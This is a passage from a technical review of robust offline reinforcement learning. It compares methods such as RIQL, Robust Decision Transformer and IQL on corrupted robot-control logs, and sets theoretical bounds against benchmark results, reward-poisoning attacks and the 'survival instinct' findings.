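| All tasks, adversarial | 25.5 | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

This is the most extensive rerun of RIQL, and RIQL's overall average under random corruption is lower than behaviour cloning's. Xu and two of the other researchers also helped develop RIQL, so unfamiliarity with the implementation probably doesn't explain the low average.

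The average is somewhat misleading. RIQL beats behaviour cloning on the walking robots and in Kitchen, where it is also slightly ahead of the ordinary Decision Transformer. It falls behind on average because of Adroit, where imitating the log already works well. Inaccurate values can then hurt performance by giving good actions too little weight.

Both RIQL and Decision Transformer score much lower with less data, and RIQL loses its advantage. On the full logs of the three walking robots, with random errors in the states, actions or rewards, RIQL averaged 61 and Decision Transformer 44. With a tenth of the trajectories, RIQL averaged 14 and Decision Transformer 21. Part of RIQL's drop may come from the new way of storing states, and perhaps from less careful tuning.

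The network architecture explains another part of the difference. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy the same kind of transformer as RDT, its scores rose substantially, especially in Adroit, but stayed below RDT's. The same change did not help UWMSG, because its value estimates were too poor for a better policy network to compensate.

RDT had the highest score in 24 of the 27 experiments with random corruption. Its largest gain over Decision Transformer came with adversarial changes to actions, where RDT averaged 45.3, Decision Transformer 22.1 and behaviour cloning 6.3. In an ablation on three of the logs, each of RDT's three changes to Decision Transformer helped on its own. Weighting the prediction errors helped most, particularly with false rewards.

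Xu and colleagues also trained policies on logs in which several parts were corrupted, then added noise to the observations the policies received during testing. RDT's scores stayed fairly stable as this noise increased, while those of RIQL and Decision Transformer fell considerably. RORL, which is designed for noisy observations but assumes a clean training log, failed on these tasks.

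## Where the proofs and the experiments agree and clash

The experiments seem to contradict the theory on four points. The most pessimistic methods fail worst, false rewards often do little harm, RIQL still works when 30% of the records are false, and it does not need the share of false records as an input.

### Pessimism that ignores false records

The guarantees for partial coverage all rely on pessimism. Yet EDAC and MSG, which penalise disagreement among value networks, lost the largest share of the scores they had reached on clean data in the tests by Yang and colleagues. False records can bias the networks without making them disagree. Suppose a state-action pair has 3,000 records with targets between 0 and 1, and 900 of them are false. The average of 3,000 targets has a sampling error of at most about 0.01, so networks trained on these records should agree closely, but the false targets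 can move the average by up to 0.3.

R-LSVI enlarges its bonus with ε and uses robust regression, while EDAC and MSG do neither. The experiments therefore show that penalizing ensemble disagreement is not enough, but they do not test the kind of pessimism used in the proofs. However, adding the theoretical bonus to EDAC and MSG would not have prevented their failure. In a tabular dataset, that bonus is at least about H√(ε/ν) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν of the data. With ε = 0.3, it exceeds H, the largest possible value, for every pair with a share below 30%. Clipping then sets the value estimates for those pairs to zero, which leaves the algorithm no basis for choosing among those actions.

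Another explanation is that EDAC and MSG search for the action with the highest estimated value, whereas IQL imitates logged actions. Yang and colleagues found that IQL's scores collapsed when they replaced imitation with such a search, but fell less when they weakened or removed the expectile step.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) report a similar pattern in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. (This is not the Xu who developed Robust Decision Transformer.) They trained four methods on the same poisoned Hopper log, and AWAC, which learns by weighted imitation as IQL does, performed much better than the other three. Weighted imitation alone does not make a method robust, though, since SQL also uses it and lost slightly more of its score than CQL under random corruption.

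Non-robust regression probably also explains part of the failure. Adding UWMSG's weights to MSG's regression doubled MSG's average score under random corruption. Yang and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to train EDAC with a Huber loss and change nothing else.

### Why false rewards often do little harm

An adversary who alters only rewards can force a loss of order dHε on any method. On the benchmark's walking robots, however, IQL did fairly well with 30% false rewards and very badly with 30% false next states. The theory does not predict that false rewards will be nearly harmless, but it is consistent with false next states being worse, since a false reward between 0 and 1 shifts a learning target by at most 1, while a false next state can shift it by up to H.

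The simplest explanation is that the benchmark's reward errors hardly change which policy is best. If an attack reverses the sign of a random 30% of the rewards, the expected logged reward for an action with true reward r is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. If it replaces 30% with noise that averages zero, the expected reward is 0.7r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so with enough data a learner can still find the best one. For IQL, a factor of 0.4 changes the imitation weights just as lowering β from 3 to 1.2 would. Errors in the next states do not cancel in this way, because randomly altering a state changes its value by an amount that does not average zero.

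This explanation predicts that random rewards will do more harm when true rewards are small. AntMaze, where the robot earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, fits the prediction. Yang and colleagues replaced 20% of its rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. The typical error per record is then about 7.7, so even an average over 60 records is off by about 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal. IQL's average scores over the four mazes were:

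| Altered part | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| State | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Action | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| Reward | 5.6 | 33.0 |
| Next state | 18.1 | 36.6 |

Here corrupted rewards harmed IQL more than corrupted next states did. But the noise in states and next states was only 0.3 times as large as in the walking tests, while the noise in rewards was the same size. Any ranking of which parts of a record are most harmful to corrupt depends on choices such as the size of the noise.

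### Learning from meaningless rewards

Some methods succeed even when every reward is false, which averaging cannot explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They tested five methods on 15 logs of walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks, training about 16,000 policies. The table gives scores for ATAC, a pessimistic actor-critic method. "Medium" logs come from one mediocre policy, "replay" logs record a learner's whole training up to that level, and "medium-expert" logs mix mediocre and expert behaviour.

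| Log | Behaviour cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first log, ATAC did better with any of the false rewards than with the true ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic method avoids situations missing from the log, whatever the rewards are, a tendency they call a survival instinct. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that stays among the logged situations for a long time must keep the robot upright.

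Their theorem assumes that the data cover the optimal policy, and its proof has two parts. The first part shows that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises the logged reward, even if that reward is wrong, among policies that almost never leave the data. This is because the method's guarantee also holds for reward functions that match the logged rewards on the data and are extremely low everywhere else. A policy that often left the data would do badly under such a function.

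Second, let b be the largest true loss among policies that solve this constrained problem for some false reward in a given class. (They write ε for b.) The suboptimality gap is then at most b plus terms that vanish as the log and the degree of pessimism grow. If an optimal policy produced all the data, b is zero, because only that policy's behaviour stays within the data.

This result is compatible with the lower bounds, even though it holds when every reward is false. In the two-armed bandit, both arms appear in the log, so a policy can stay within the data and still choose the wrong arm. In that case b is 0.5 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The theorem helps only when the choice of what to record provides information about good behaviour.

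The replay logs, which Yang and colleagues used for their main tests, have little of this bias. Li and colleagues propose measuring it as the best possible return divided by the shortfall under the worst of the three false rewards. With 100 as the best score, the measure calculated from ATAC's results is about 12 for Hopper's medium log, but only 1.4 to 1.9 for the three replay logs. All HalfCheetah episodes have the same length, so survival carries no information there, and ATAC trained on false rewards scored close to or below behaviour cloning. Averaging therefore better explains the results under the benchmark's mild reward damage.

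The survival instinct may also help explain why false next states do damage. Pessimistic methods are protected against false rewards because they treat an action as dangerous if it seems to lead outside the data. When noise turns 30% of the next states into impossible postures, good actions can seem dangerous too, which weakens that protection.

### A later test and the records of falls

Xu and colleagues later also trained methods on logs with every reward negated. Some of their scores were much lower than Li and colleagues', and others were much higher. On Hopper's medium-expert log, TD3+BC fell from 105.9 to 16.9, whereas all five methods that Li and colleagues tested scored between 88 and 96 on that log with negated rewards. On Walker2d's medium log, CQL fell only from 81.8 to 67.7, but it scored 14.5 in the earlier study.

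How the studies treat falls could explain both differences. Li and colleagues delete the records in which Hopper or Walker2d falls before they train on false rewards, because a fall ends the episode and a learner could otherwise learn to fall as a way to stay within the data permanently. With reversed rewards, staying upright is penalized at every step, and a fall ends the penalties. If Xu and colleagues kept these records, the reversed rewards would have favored making the robot fall when they trained TD3+BC.

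Deleting the records lowers scores even when the rewards are true. CQL's score on Walker2d's medium log drops from 81.4 to 2.1, and IQL's score on Hopper's replay log drops from 61.0 to 6.1. Many of the low scores that Li and colleagues report for CQL and IQL are therefore weak evidence of the effect of false rewards. ATAC is less affected and scores 99.4 on Hopper's replay log with the falls deleted.

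The robot-arm tasks depend on a similar choice. Li and colleagues end each episode when the arm reaches its goal and mark the final state. They note that the data would generally have no useful bias in the original environment, where every episode has the same length.

A method that is robust because it ignores false rewards may ignore correct ones too. If a hospital's log contains only overcautious prescriptions, better outcome measurements may not be enough to correct the policy. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling rewards cannot easily remove social biases from the data. They recommend training every method on false rewards as a control, to measure how much of its benchmark performance comes from using the rewards.

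### How far the benchmark attacks are from the worst case

None of the bounds is informative when 30% of the records are false, yet RIQL kept about four fifths of its clean score. Yang and colleagues write that their corruption matches the ε-contamination of Zhang and colleagues, and both do allow any part of a record to be false. But a worst-case adversary could falsify all the records of any action that appears in fewer than 30% of them, whereas the benchmark attacks pick records at random and limit the size of each change.

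Stronger attacks were slow to appear. Wu and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Ma and others that altered the rewards in offline data to force a learner towards a chosen policy, and that covered two kinds of learner with known structure. In 2022, Wu and colleagues still called it an open problem to poison an offline dataset without knowing which algorithm would learn from it.

Xu and colleagues aimed to solve this problem for rewards. Their attack, like two others they adapted from online learning, may change the rewards by no more in total than reversing a random 30% of them would. They tested six combinations of log and learning method, with five runs each:

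| Log and method | Clean | Random 30% reversed | Their attack | Lowest of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| HalfCheetah, replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Walker2d, replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
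| Hopper, replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Average | 81.4 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.4 |

On Walker2d's replay log, IQL lost 2% of its score to random reversals and 60% to the designed attack. The RIQL benchmark uses random reversals as its adversarial reward test, so IQL's good results there overstate its resistance to a deliberate attack on rewards. No attack was strongest everywhere. One of the adapted attacks cut IQL's score on HalfCheetah to 1.7, while Xu and colleagues' own attack left it at 37.8. They did not test RIQL, and its resistance to such attacks remains unknown.

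*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that targets rare behaviour, the weakness that the lower bounds also exploit. It reports that changing 1% of the data by 5% can reduce performance by 90%, and that an attacker who sees only 1% of the data achieves 86% of the effect of one who sees all of it. The attack may not typically be this effective. If these results hold for methods such as RIQL, scattered errors in 30% of the records are a much easier test than carefully chosen changes in 1%.

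Zhou and colleagues explain the damage with a bound that grows exponentially with the length of an action sequence. This bound is only an upper limit, and probably a loose one. Their bound for single steps is proportional to the coverage ratio C, so adding it up over l steps should give about l times C, not C to the power l. The measured damage supports the idea that rare behaviour is vulnerable, but it does not confirm exponential growth.

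Weak attacks explain only part of the difference between the bounds and the measured scores. Suppose exactly 30% of the records of every state-action pair are false, so that the adversary cannot concentrate them. Least squares can then be wrong by up to 0.3H at each step, and the usual argument bounds the gap by 0.6H², which exceeds the largest possible gap, H, for any horizon of two steps or more. The bound assumes that every error is as large as possible and points in the most harmful direction. In the benchmark, many errors cancel. The robots' physics is also deterministic, so a Huber loss can discard extreme targets without discarding real but rare outcomes.

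### Settings that depend on the answer

Under partial coverage, the theoretical methods need ε or ζ as an input. RIQL does not, but its three tuned settings also determine how strongly it guards against corruption. For AntMaze, Yang and colleagues list 16 more combinations of these settings, and none matches the one they recommend when all parts of the records may be corrupted. One uses a threshold of 0.05, outside the range they say they searched.

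If Yang and colleagues compared the settings by clean returns and tested each of the 24 combinations as in the final tests, with four training runs and ten episodes per run, they used 960 clean episodes per experiment. Full-length episodes would total 960,000 steps, about three times as many as in the Walker2d log. A learner with that much clean experience is no longer working offline. In the two-armed bandit, one clean trial of arm 1 would be enough to answer the question that no offline method can answer.

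Li and colleagues describe their procedure more fully. For each log and each kind of false reward, they tried up to four settings with two training runs each (three for the robot arm), chose the setting with the best true return, then reported ten new runs. The new runs remove the luck of selection, which can be large. On Hopper's medium-expert log with random rewards, a pessimistic method called PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 in the new runs. But they still chose settings using true returns, which a user whose rewards are all false would not have. Decision Transformer's scores suggest that tuning does not fully explain their results. They did not tune it, and on Hopper's medium log it scored between 62 and 64 whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated.

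A single default setting might work almost as well, and then not knowing ε would matter little in practice. Yang and colleagues found that RIQL needs less tuning when its policy outputs a probability distribution instead of a single action. With 10% of each part corrupted, this version sometimes scored higher and varied less between runs. The single-action version, which they used for the main results, can do better on average when more of the data is corrupted. A user without a simulator might reasonably prefer the first version, but most of the published scores are for the second.

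### Where theory and experiment agree

The proofs and experiments agree most clearly on robust regression. In both, reducing the influence of extreme targets helps most when the targets have no known bound, and helps less against corrupted states and actions.

Giving uncertain records less weight also works in the proofs and, less reliably, in the experiments. UWMSG scored higher than MSG in 21 of the 24 comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. Some of its largest gains came with randomly altered actions, even though the theorem of Ye and colleagues assumes that the logged actions are true. Yang and colleagues also found that RIQL's quantile lowers the values of logged actions more for altered records than for clean ones. However, UWMSG's weights gave little protection against false next states.

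The theory also predicts that some error remains however large the log becomes, if the corrupted fraction stays the same. The experiments are consistent with this, since even the best methods score lower on corrupted logs with hundreds of thousands of records than on clean ones. But they do not separate permanent error from ordinary sampling error. That would require enlarging a log repeatedly while keeping the corrupted fraction fixed. The loss should then level off if the false records are concentrated on one important action, but shrink towards zero if rewards are reversed at random, because the expected rewards still rank the policies correctly.
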